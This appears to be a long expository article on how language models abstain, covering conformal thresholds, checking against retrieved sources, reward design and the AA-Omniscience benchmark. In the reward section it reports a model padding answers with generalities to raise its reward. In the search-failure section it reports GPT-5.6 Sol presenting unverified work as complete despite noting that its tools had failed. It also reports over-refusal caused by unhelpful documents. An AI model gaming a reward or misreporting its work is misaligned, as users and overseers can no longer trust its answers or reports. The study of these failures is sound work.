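In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for the science questions in ARC-Challenge, with a target of 10 percent wrong answers. When the score was the probability that Qwen3-4B gave to its chosen option, the system answered 85 percent of the questions and got 7.0 percent of those wrong. When the score came from a probe trained to predict correctness, the system answered 5 percent and got 1.3 percent of those wrong. It answered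 only 29 percent when the score was the probability from Gemma-3-4B, which often spreads its probability over several options even when it is right.

A self-report can be useful here even if it involves no introspection and the model overstates its confidence, because the known answers to the held-out questions determine how much the system relies on it.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

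Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues named their method conformal abstention, after conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out data to turn scores into guarantees. Their method limits the chance that the system answers a question and is wrong, counted over all questions, including those on which it abstains. In the worked example this is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percent. The developer chooses the most lenient threshold for which

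(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where n is the number of held-out questions. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. Here the left side is 19/1,001, so the threshold qualifies for any target down to 1.9 percent.

The margin is only 0.1 points because this guarantee is weaker than the one above. It ensures only that the error rate meets the target on average over all the sets of held-out questions the developer might have drawn. The true rate may exceed the target with the particular set she has. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe versions that hold for 95 percent of the sets, and the best of these performed about as well with thousands of held-out questions.

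A limit on errors per question is a poor guide to how far to trust an answer. Suppose a second system answers only 100 of the 1,000 questions and also makes 18 errors. Both systems answer 1.8 percent of the questions wrongly, but 18 percent of the second system's answers are wrong, compared with 3 percent for the system that answers 600. Errors per question matter to a developer who wants to limit the total number of false statements, but a user looking at an answer needs to know the selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong.

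The puzzle experiment shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With answer probabilities as the score, the system answered 8.4 percent of all questions wrongly, which met the 10 percent target. But it abstained on 22 percent of the questions, so about 10.8 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

Errors per question are easier to bound than selective risk because a stricter threshold can only remove wrong answers. Selective risk can go up as the threshold gets stricter, since right answers drop out too. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a flaw of this kind in LEC, an earlier method that aims to bound selective risk on average. With a target of 20 percent, LEC adds 0.8 for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.2 for each right one, so four right answers offset one wrong one.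 It then picks the most lenient threshold with a total of −1 or less. A lucky run of right answers can bring the total down at a threshold that is too lenient. In an artificial case with 25 held-out questions, they calculated that LEC's selective risk is 20.8 percent.

The repaired method starts from a cautious threshold certified on separate questions, then relaxes it to allow only a limited number of additional answers. This greatly reduces how many questions the model can answer. On TriviaQA, again with a target of 20 percent, LEC let Qwen2.5-7B answer 35 percent of the questions, with 19.9 percent of the answers wrong, while the repaired method let it answer only 0.4 percent of the questions. Standard methods that test thresholds for high-probability guarantees allowed more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons. For most developers, the test with a 95 percent bound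 looks like the better choice.

### What the later methods guarantee

COIN bounds selective risk with 95 percent confidence. Wang, Duan and colleagues tested it on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. With Qwen2.5-14B and a target risk of 15 percent, COIN kept 85 percent of the model's right answers, while an earlier method kept 49 percent. At a target of 19 percent, COIN kept all of them, but the model could probably meet that target without abstaining, since Dong and Shinnou found that it gets only about 17 percent of the questions wrong when it answers everything.

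Dong and Shinnou's own method, CIC, bounds the same quantity. Without a threshold, Llama-3.1-8B answered 11.5 percent of TriviaQA questions incorrectly. With a target of 5 percent, CIC let it answer 72 percent of the questions, and 4.2 percent of those answers were wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, no threshold qualified in 34 of 100 random splits of the data into held-out and test questions, and in the other splits the model answered 24 percent of the questions on average.

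The experiments don't use the correction that Dong and Shinnou's proof requires. They also lack the protection of the stopping rule, because they check every threshold and keep the most lenient one that passes, even if a stricter one has failed. This did no visible harm in most of the tests, and the exceptions were tests where thresholds rarely qualified. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a target of 5 percent, a threshold qualified in only 14 of the 100 divisions, and the average selective risk in those 14 was 5.5 percent. Even with the correction, the proof's guarantee would allow this excess, because the 86 divisions without a threshold count as successes. A threshold is most likely to qualify when the held-out questions happen to make the risk look low, so a developer should be wary of one that barely passes.

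SAFER, a method by Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, bounds something else. The system samples several answers, filters out the doubtful ones and gives the user the set that remains. SAFER limits the chance that this set contains no acceptable answer. If α is the permitted chance that sampling finds none, and β the permitted chance that the filter then removes every acceptable one, the overall limit is

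α + β − αβ

With both of SAFER's risk levels set to 5 percent, the limit on answer sets that lack an acceptable answer is 9.75 percent. On TriviaQA, the rate for five models ranged from 7.7 to 8.9 percent. A set with one right answer and four wrong ones counts as a success, even though the user still has to work out which answer is right, so these figures don't measure how often a single answer would be wrong.

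### When the new questions are different

All of these guarantees assume that the new questions and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that the same questions would be equally probable in any order. A random split of one benchmark satisfies this assumption, and nearly all the results above come from such splits. Users of a real system may violate it by asking about other subjects, or by asking harder questions once they have looked up the easy ones.

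Even a change in the instructions can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On the same kind of science questions, the selective risk rose from 7.3 to 20.3 percent, twice the target. Resetting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7 percent but cut coverage from 67 to 36 percent. A more formal wording of the original prompt made almost no difference. Developers can't tell in advance which changes will matter, so they have to recheck the threshold whenever the prompt or the model changes.

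A threshold can also be too strict when it was set on a different set of questions. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on a harder version of the MMLU exam and applied them to the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29 percent of the questions, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none. With a threshold set on ARC-Challenge itself, Llama answered about 70 percent. For Llama, 25 graded science questions were too few to certify a new threshold, 50 gave a coverage of 28 percent, and 500 brought coverage back to about 70 percent.

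The guarantee also depends on accurate grading. Random grading mistakes tend to make the system abstain more often. When most answers are right, most of these mistakes mark a right answer as wrong, so the model looks less accurate than it is. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the marks at random, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85 to 57 percent. Flipping 10 percent reduced it to 9 percent.

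A lenient grader makes the measured error rate too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini Pro compare the long answers to their puzzles with the reference answers, and checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. They set the grading cutoff so that 4 of the 100 were wrong. By the same formula as before, (4 + 1)/101, the true error rate could be about 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

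Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer, and by that standard Qwen2.5-7B got only 12.5 percent wrong. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that the same model had to leave about 65 percent of TriviaQA unanswered to bring its selective risk down to 20 percent. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but lenient grading probably explains much of the gap. A certificate of "5 percent wrong" is hard to interpret without knowing what the grader accepted as right.

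### When the average hides a weak subject

Suppose that, of the 600 answers with 18 errors, 540 are about general knowledge, with 6 errors, and 60 are about medicine, with 12 errors. The selective risk is 1.1 percent for general knowledge and 20 percent for medicine, but the average is still 3 percent and its upper bound still 4.4 percent. Although the bound is correct for the average, it would badly mislead a patient who relied on it for medical answers. It also holds only for the same mix of questions. If half of the answered questions were about medicine, the average risk would be 10.6 percent, although the system had become no worse at either subject.

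Salem and colleagues produced this kind of failure deliberately. They divided the ARC-Challenge questions into easy, medium and hard, and set a single threshold using equal numbers of each, with a target of 10 percent. Half of the test questions were hard and 17 percent were easy. Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 47 percent of 500 random trials, and Llama-3.1-8B in 32 percent. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model ever exceeded the target.

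They had first used each model's own confidence to decide which questions were hard, which might have exaggerated the effect, since the threshold used the same scores. When they sorted the questions by another model's scores instead, the single threshold still failed in 31 to 39 percent of trials. The separate thresholds failed in 2 percent of trials for Qwen and Llama and in 7 percent for Gemma-3-4B, whose scores were already poor.

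Group-wise calibration needs enough graded answers in every group. In the medical example, a stricter threshold might let through 30 answers with 1 error. The measured risk is then 3.3 percent, but the upper bound on the true risk is 14.9 percent, far above a target of 5 percent. At the same error rate, the developer would need roughly 500 medical answers to get the bound below 5 percent. Until she has them, the system has to abstain on all medical questions. She also has to correct for testing several groups at once, just as she does for testing several thresholds.

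Salem and colleagues' full method includes this correction and uses a broader group when a narrow one has too little data. On ARC-Challenge, selective risk never exceeded the target with Qwen or Llama, but coverage fell from 85 to 48 percent for Qwen and from 70 to 48 percent for Llama. Qwen's selective risk fell to 1.8 percent, so the system was abstaining on many questions it could have answered within a 10 percent target. On the harder version of MMLU, the models answered almost no questions.

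Separate thresholds help only with groups that the developer has thought of and that the system can recognize when a question arrives. Errors that come from a strong false association are hard to catch this way, because they occur on popular subjects alongside many right answers. For example, the wrong answer that Obama was born in Chicago may well score above the threshold for American presidents.

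## Checking answers against retrieved sources

If a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, a confidence threshold will let it through. Looking up the answer can catch the error, because almost any biography of Obama gives his birthplace as Honolulu. A retrieval system searches the web or a collection of documents and gives the model the text it finds, either before the model answers, to supply facts, or afterwards, to check a draft.

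### Checking a draft with three claims

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a passage about a booklet called *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety*. According to the passage, the British Railways Board published the booklet in 1991. The board ran most of Great Britain's railways at the time.

Suppose a user asks who published the booklet and what happened to the publisher. The model drafts this answer: "The British Railways Board published it. The board ceased to exist in 1997. It had given copies to schools free of charge."

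The system first splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own, so "it" in the last sentence becomes "the British Railways Board". It then searches for text on each claim. Suppose it finds only the passage above. A checking model compares each claim with the passage and assigns the claim one of three verdicts.

| Claim | Evidence in the passage | Verdict | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
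| The British Railways Board published the booklet | Names the board as publisher | Supported | Keeps the claim |
| The board ceased to exist in 1997 | Gives 2001 as the end date | Contradicted | Changes the year to 2001 |
| The board gave copies to schools free of charge | Nothing about distribution | Not addressed | Searches again, then hedges or drops the claim |

The user then reads that the British Railways Board published the booklet and ceased to exist in 2001. If she had asked only whether schools got free copies, the system would have had no claims left to show her and should have abstained.

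A claim marked "not addressed", such as the one about free copies, may well be true, so a system that treats all such claims as false will discard correct information. But treating them as harmless lets through any fabrication too obscure for the search to find evidence against it.

### Relevant, sufficient and true

A source can be relevant to a question without answering it. If the question is when the board ceased to exist, a page saying the board ran trains until 1997 is relevant but doesn't give the answer. A checker that misses this distinction might count the page as support for the wrong year.

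Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient. Text that contradicts itself is insufficient unless it gives a way to resolve the conflict.

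A sufficient text can still be false. A page that wrongly gave 1999 as the year the board was dissolved would still count as sufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this definition so that a system could judge sufficiency while a user waits, without knowing the right answer. They labelled 115 question-text pairs by hand, including some whose texts mentioned the right names but not the answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93 percent of the labels.

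The difference between support and truth was already clear in GopherCite, an early system from the AI company DeepMind. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how GopherCite searched the web, drafted several answers, and attached a word-for-word quote to each. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored each answer together with its quote. The system showed the user the highest-scoring answer, or abstained if its score was too low.

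Human raters found 80 percent of GopherCite's answers to a selection of real search queries both plausible and supported by the quote given with them. When the system declined the lowest-scoring third of the questions, raters found this of 90 percent of the answers it gave. But the raters judged whether the quote supported the answer, not whether the answer was true, and GopherCite did not check whether the pages its search returned were reliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, genuine quotes sometimes supported false claims.

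### Answering without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues used their hand-labelled questions to see how models from 2024 responded to sufficient and insufficient text.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
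| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All four models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient text, but three of them answered more than a third wrongly. The models also made mistakes when the text was sufficient, so better search would not have removed every error. In some of Joren and colleagues' other tests, a model failed to combine facts from different parts of the text, and in others the source disagreed with the reference answer. The hand-labelled set is so small that each question counts for about two percentage points. Newer models may do better.

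Models also abstained less once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84 to 52 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 19 percent. Much of this drop is expected, because the text often supplies the answer. However, Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes models more confident.

Abstaining whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would lose many right answers. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the checker classified the text as insufficient for 55 percent of the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro still got half of those right. Abstaining on all of them would have removed about 27 right answers per 100 questions and prevented at most 28 wrong ones. The model was sometimes right because it could answer without the text, or because the text supplied information it lacked. Some questions also had only two possible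 answers, so a guess was often right.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence in a simple formula that predicts errors, and set a threshold on the result. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that often need several facts, this improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by over 5 percent compared with using confidence alone, when the model answered about 70 percent of the questions. For Gemma on Musique, the verdict had no weight in the fitted formula, so including it didn't improve accuracy.

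Training a model to notice insufficient text worked badly. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 questions whose text was insufficient. On Musique, tuning lowered the model's abstention rate from 12 to 2 percent and raised its rate of wrong answers from 59 to 75 percent. The other 1,600 examples all gave an answer, whether or not the text contained it, which probably taught the model to answer even when the text was insufficient.

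### How unhelpful documents change refusals

Unhelpful text can also lead a model to refuse questions it could have answered without it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions in Chinese. They first sampled the model's answers without documents to find which questions it could answer from memory. They then gave it ten documents per question. In one condition, none of the documents helped, although all resembled the question in wording or meaning. In the other, one contained the answer.

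Without documents, the model refused 3 percent of the questions, none of which it could answer. With ten unhelpful documents, it refused 36 percent of all questions and the same share of those it could have answered from memory, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with what it knew. Only 17 percent of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 41 percent without documents. When one of the ten documents was helpful, the model stopped refusing and 86 percent of its answers were right.

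Zhou and colleagues then compared two kinds of training. R-Tuning, described earlier, uses examples without documents and teaches the model to refuse questions it got wrong. In-context fine-tuning adds documents to the training examples. One version used only unhelpful documents and trained the model to give the right answer if it knew it and to refuse otherwise. Another used only helpful documents and trained the model to always give the right answer. The mixed version combined the unhelpful-document examples with examples that contained both kinds of document and had the right answer as the target.

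| Training | Unhelpful documents: refused | Refused, of those it could answer | Share of answers right | One helpful document: refused | Share of answers right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36% | 36% | 17% | 0% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 72% | 68% | 29% | 7% | 85% |
| In-context, unhelpful documents | 42% | 27% | 58% | 23% | 84% |
| In-context, helpful documents | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 83% |
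| In-context, mixed | 6% | 2% | 44% | 0% | 83% |

R-Tuning made over-refusal much worse. Training with unhelpful documents reduced it and more than tripled the share of answers that were right, apparently because the model learned to ignore the documents and rely on its memory. Ignoring them was a drawback when one contained the answer, because the model then refused 23 percent of the questions. The versions trained with helpful documents avoided over-refusal mainly because they hardly ever refused anything. When all ten documents were unhelpful, more than half of their answers were wrong.

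None of these versions handled both conditions well, so Zhou and colleagues added a check outside the model. It measured how consistent the model's answers were with and without the documents, and used the difference to decide whether the model should rely on memory, use the documents or abstain. For the model trained with unhelpful documents, the check cut over-refusal to 18 percent, compared with 46 percent for a single threshold on consistency. Both figures come from tests with ten unhelpful documents, which the researchers call an idealized condition.

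### Rewarding answers that no document contradicts

Retrieved documents can also be used to reward a model during training, so that the trained model doesn't need to search when it answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point if a checker found no contradiction between its response and retrieved documents, and 0 if it found even one contradicted claim in a long response.

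The questions came from real conversations with chatbots. Before training, each question's reference response was used as a web search query, and up to ten of the resulting pages were stored. During training, a program picked the most relevant parts of those pages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the model's whole response in one pass.

This reward gives "I don't know" the same point as a right answer, because no document contradicts it. A model trained on this reward alone could maximize it by always abstaining. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. The original model nearly always answered, so abstaining on everything would be a large change. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative responses that contained little to contradict.

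The results were good with a suitable penalty. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on the science questions in GPQA. In both tests, the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Some entries are calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
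| PopQA | Before | 20% | 71% | 8% | 22% |
| PopQA | After | 18% | 27% | 55% | 40% |
| GPQA | Before | 49% | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| GPQA | After | 44% | 28% | 28% | 61% |

On PopQA, training removed 44 wrong answers and about 2 right ones per 100 questions. It had not erased the facts from the model, since accuracy was unchanged when the researchers told the model to guess. But 60 percent of the answers the trained model still gave on PopQA were wrong, so a user could not have relied on them.

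Chen and colleagues also trained a copy with a reward equal to the share of its claims that the documents supported. In long answers, this cut the share of wrong claims from 62 to 41 percent, compared with 37.5 percent under the all-or-nothing reward. But the model learned to increase its reward by adding safe generalities and true but irrelevant facts. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates the general quality of responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9. Padding doesn't help under the all-or-nothing reward, because each extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward.

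That reward has a weakness too, since it scores a claim that no document addresses as if it were correct. A model could in principle learn to invent details too obscure for the stored pages to contradict. This seems not to have happened on a large scale. When the researchers tested the model on biographies, counting every unsupported claim as an error, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

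### Error rates with and without search

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it tested seven models on long factual answers with browsing turned off. Their average error rates on FactScore ranged from 3.7 to 37.7 percent. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported errors in up to 10.9 percent of responses without browsing and up to 5.8 percent with it, so browsing roughly halved the maximum reported rate.

OpenAI's 2026 documents mostly report improvement over an earlier model. VentureBeat reported in March that OpenAI found GPT-5.3 Instant made 26.8 percent fewer errors than its predecessor on medical, financial and legal questions when it used the web, and 19.7 percent fewer when it relied on its own knowledge. These percentages show that both modes improved, but not how many errors remained in either.

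OpenAI attributes better web answers partly to a better balance between search results and the model's own knowledge. For example, the model uses what it already knows to put recent news in context. This may help users, but a retrieved page will then not cover everything in the answer.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on that model, a grading model with web access looked for factual errors in responses to three sets of difficult prompts. It measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of two versions, had roughly 60 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke errors, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. It also did not report separate figures for answers with and without search.

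A newer model can abstain less often than its predecessor. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

### False sources, checking errors and failed searches

Checking answers against retrieved sources works only partly if the sources are unreliable. If four websites copy a wrong date from a fifth, a checker may find five pages that agree but amount to one piece of evidence. A developer can trace claims to their origin and count only independent sources, or limit the search to a trusted collection. Limiting the search leaves more claims unaddressed and doesn't fully solve the problem. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could pick misleading quotes even from authoritative sources. They suggested debate as a possible remedy, in which a model could be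 rewarded for pointing out misleading quotes.

The checking model makes mistakes too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker judges 93 percent of true claims and 93 percent of false ones correctly. It will catch about 46 of the false claims but also flag about 67 true ones, so most of the claims it flags will be true. Removing every flagged claim would cut the error rate from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent, but it would also remove 7 percent of the true claims. The checker is more likely to make at least one mistake in a longer answer. If its mistakes are independent, it will judge all three claims in a short answer correctly 80 percent of the time, but all ten claims in a longer one only 48 percent of the time.

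False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that the model it used to detect fabricated facts in simulated ChatGPT conversations had lower precision, meaning that more of its flags were false alarms. It also found that such fabrications were very rare. A developer can measure the checker's mistakes on claims that people have already verified and decide how strong a contradiction must be before the system removes a claim. This works less well if the checker has learned the same falsehoods as the answering model and interprets an ambiguous passage to fit them.

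Some questions have no answer in any document the system can reach. The fact may never have been published, or the sources may conflict. Joren and colleagues' results show that abstaining on all such questions would withhold many right answers, while answering them all would produce many wrong ones. A hedged answer can be better, especially if it includes a note that the search found no source. The developer can also fall back on a confidence threshold, but should set it using held-out questions for which the search failed, because the model's accuracy on those may be much lower than its average.

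Right-or-wrong grading favors a guess over an abstention, so it also encourages a model to bluff when a search fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a direct test of this, in which the model received a task that would normally need a search but had no working search tool. OpenAI measured how often the final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

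A model may notice that a search failed and still leave that out of its answer. In some of the July tests with faulty tools, GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable but could still present unverified work as complete in its final response. The software that runs the search can record the failure and require the model to hedge or abstain, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the model to report it.

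## Auditing answers and abstentions with unseen questions

A developer who has trained a model to abstain, set a threshold or added a search still needs to know how often the finished system is wrong when it answers. Her own test results tend to make the system look better than it is, because she has usually made many choices based on them. In an audit, someone else asks the finished system new questions and counts its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the auditor keeps the questions secret, the developer can't fit the system to them, even by accident.

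The auditor doesn't need to know how the system decides when to abstain. She can test a commercial model without seeing its hidden states or confidence scores, and compare it with models that other companies trained quite differently.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has run an audit of this kind, called AA-Omniscience, since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or removed unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the final question specified a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tried the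 questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

Each model answers from memory, without documents or search. The instructions ask for just the answer and tell the model to make it clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model then compares the response with a reference answer and classes it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coke made from coal, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader should count "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value as not attempted.

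The test gives no credit for listing the right answer as one of several possibilities. In one of the examples written for the grader, a model responds that it doesn't know who first proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the response counts as no attempt, just like "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 1.1, which came out in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, still on 42 topics. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

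### What the three scores measure

Let c, p, i and a be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, partially correctly, incorrectly and not at all. Together they add up to 1. The three scores are

accuracy = c

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its accuracy is 50 percent and its net score is 30. Its hallucination rate is 40 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it did not get fully right. Only 20 of its 75 answers, or about 27 percent, are wrong, but a reader could easily take a "hallucination rate" of 40 percent to mean that two in five answers are false.

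In the net score, a wrong answer lowers the total by as much as a right one raises it. By the break-even formula for penalties, answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50 percent. That is a low threshold for claiming to know something. Someone who thinks a treaty probably dates from 1848, but puts the chance at only 55 percent, doesn't know the date, yet under this rule she would score better on average by stating it than by abstaining.

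The instructions also don't give the size of the penalty. A model that abstains unless it is 80 percent sure follows them reasonably, but it scores lower than one that answers when it is 55 percent sure. Stating the penalty with each question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would remove this ambiguity.

Jackson and colleagues were more concerned that the penalty might be too harsh. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested in 2025. They suggest possibly deducting only half a point for a wrong answer in a future version. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. But the break-even confidence would fall to 33 percent, so the score would reward answers that are more likely wrong than right.

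### Results from late 2026

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4 percent, followed by Carbon at 11 percent. Opus 5.5's rate was 50 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

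A user will want to know what share of a model's answers are false. The firm's three scores don't include this figure, but it follows from two of them. Write N for the net score divided by 100 and H for the hallucination rate. Since N = c − i and H = i/(1 − c), the share of questions answered wrongly is

i = H × (1 − N) / (1 + H)

For Carbon this is 0.11 × 0.46 / 1.11, or 4.6 percent of all questions. Adding the net score gives an accuracy of 58.6 percent. Right and wrong answers together make up 63.2 percent of questions, so about 7 percent of those answers were wrong. The same calculation gives about 21 percent for Opus 5.5. The firm lists Fable 5.1's accuracy as 68 percent, and subtracting its net score of 46 leaves 22 percent of all questions answered wrong.

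| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

The inputs all come from version 1.1. They are also consistent, since the calculated accuracy of 65 percent for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort is close to the 66 percent the firm lists for the same model one effort setting lower. Rounding in the published scores could shift the results for Carbon and Opus 5.5 by about half a point, and the result for Fable 5.1 by about one point.

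Partially correct answers are a larger uncertainty, because the published scores group them with abstentions. The last column leaves them out. If Carbon gave two such answers per 100 questions, counting them as acceptable would lower its share of wrong answers to 7.0 percent, and counting them as wrong would raise it to 10.1 percent. Calling them false would be harsh, since many are true but imprecise, like "25" for 24.8.

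The model with the highest accuracy in the table also has the largest share of wrong answers. A larger penalty for wrong answers would widen the gap between the models. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, answering would raise a model's expected score only when its confidence was above 90 percent. Under that penalty, the same responses would give Carbon a score of about 18, Opus 5.5 about −91 and Fable 5.1 about −130. The models might have abstained more if the instructions had stated such a penalty.

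These results go out of date quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released in mid-November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same time. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra on version 1.1. Astra's hallucination rate was 59 percent, higher than that of Opus 5.5. But if Astra's accuracy was 70 percent, for example, only about 20 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, a slightly smaller share than for Opus 5.5.

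The best net score on the original version of this test rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 44 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's large gain over its predecessor mainly to a drop in the hallucination rate, from 92 to 51 percent at maximum effort. The model's accuracy rose only modestly, so it improved mostly by guessing less often.

### Why one score is not enough

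A system that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the results table for the original version, at 1 percent. A model that small can store few of the expert facts in the test, so it probably abstained almost every time.

The hallucination rate can also mislead readers about how far to trust the answers a model does give. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26 percent and GPT-5 had one of 81 percent. Combined with their accuracies of 16 and 39 percent, these rates imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and about 49 for GPT-5. Haiku made far fewer false statements in total, but a user who received an answer from it had no more reason to trust that answer than one from GPT-5. Leaving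 partial answers aside, 58 percent of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56 percent of GPT-5's.

Learning more facts can even raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 percent. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had abstained on, it gets 70 right and still 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10/30, or 33 percent.

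For the same reason, Argon's rate of 4 percent doesn't establish that its answers are more reliable than Carbon's. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it got at most about 48 percent of the questions right. The share of its answers that were wrong was lower than Carbon's if it got more than about a third of the questions right, and higher if it got fewer right.

Accuracy has the opposite fault, because it counts a wrong answer and an abstention the same. Artificial Analysis uses both measures in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5 percent. A system that always abstained would get full marks for its hallucination rate and none for accuracy.

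### Telling good judgment from caution

A model can reduce its share of wrong answers by judging better when to abstain, or just by abstaining more. Carbon gave about 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Opus 5.5, but also about 7 fewer right ones. Opus 5.5 might get similar results if it abstained more often. We can't tell from AA-Omniscience whether it would, because the results don't include what a model would have answered if it hadn't abstained.

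In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose the Refusal Index to measure a model's judgment about when to refuse. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If telling a model to be more careful makes it refuse every question more often without changing the order, the index stays the same.

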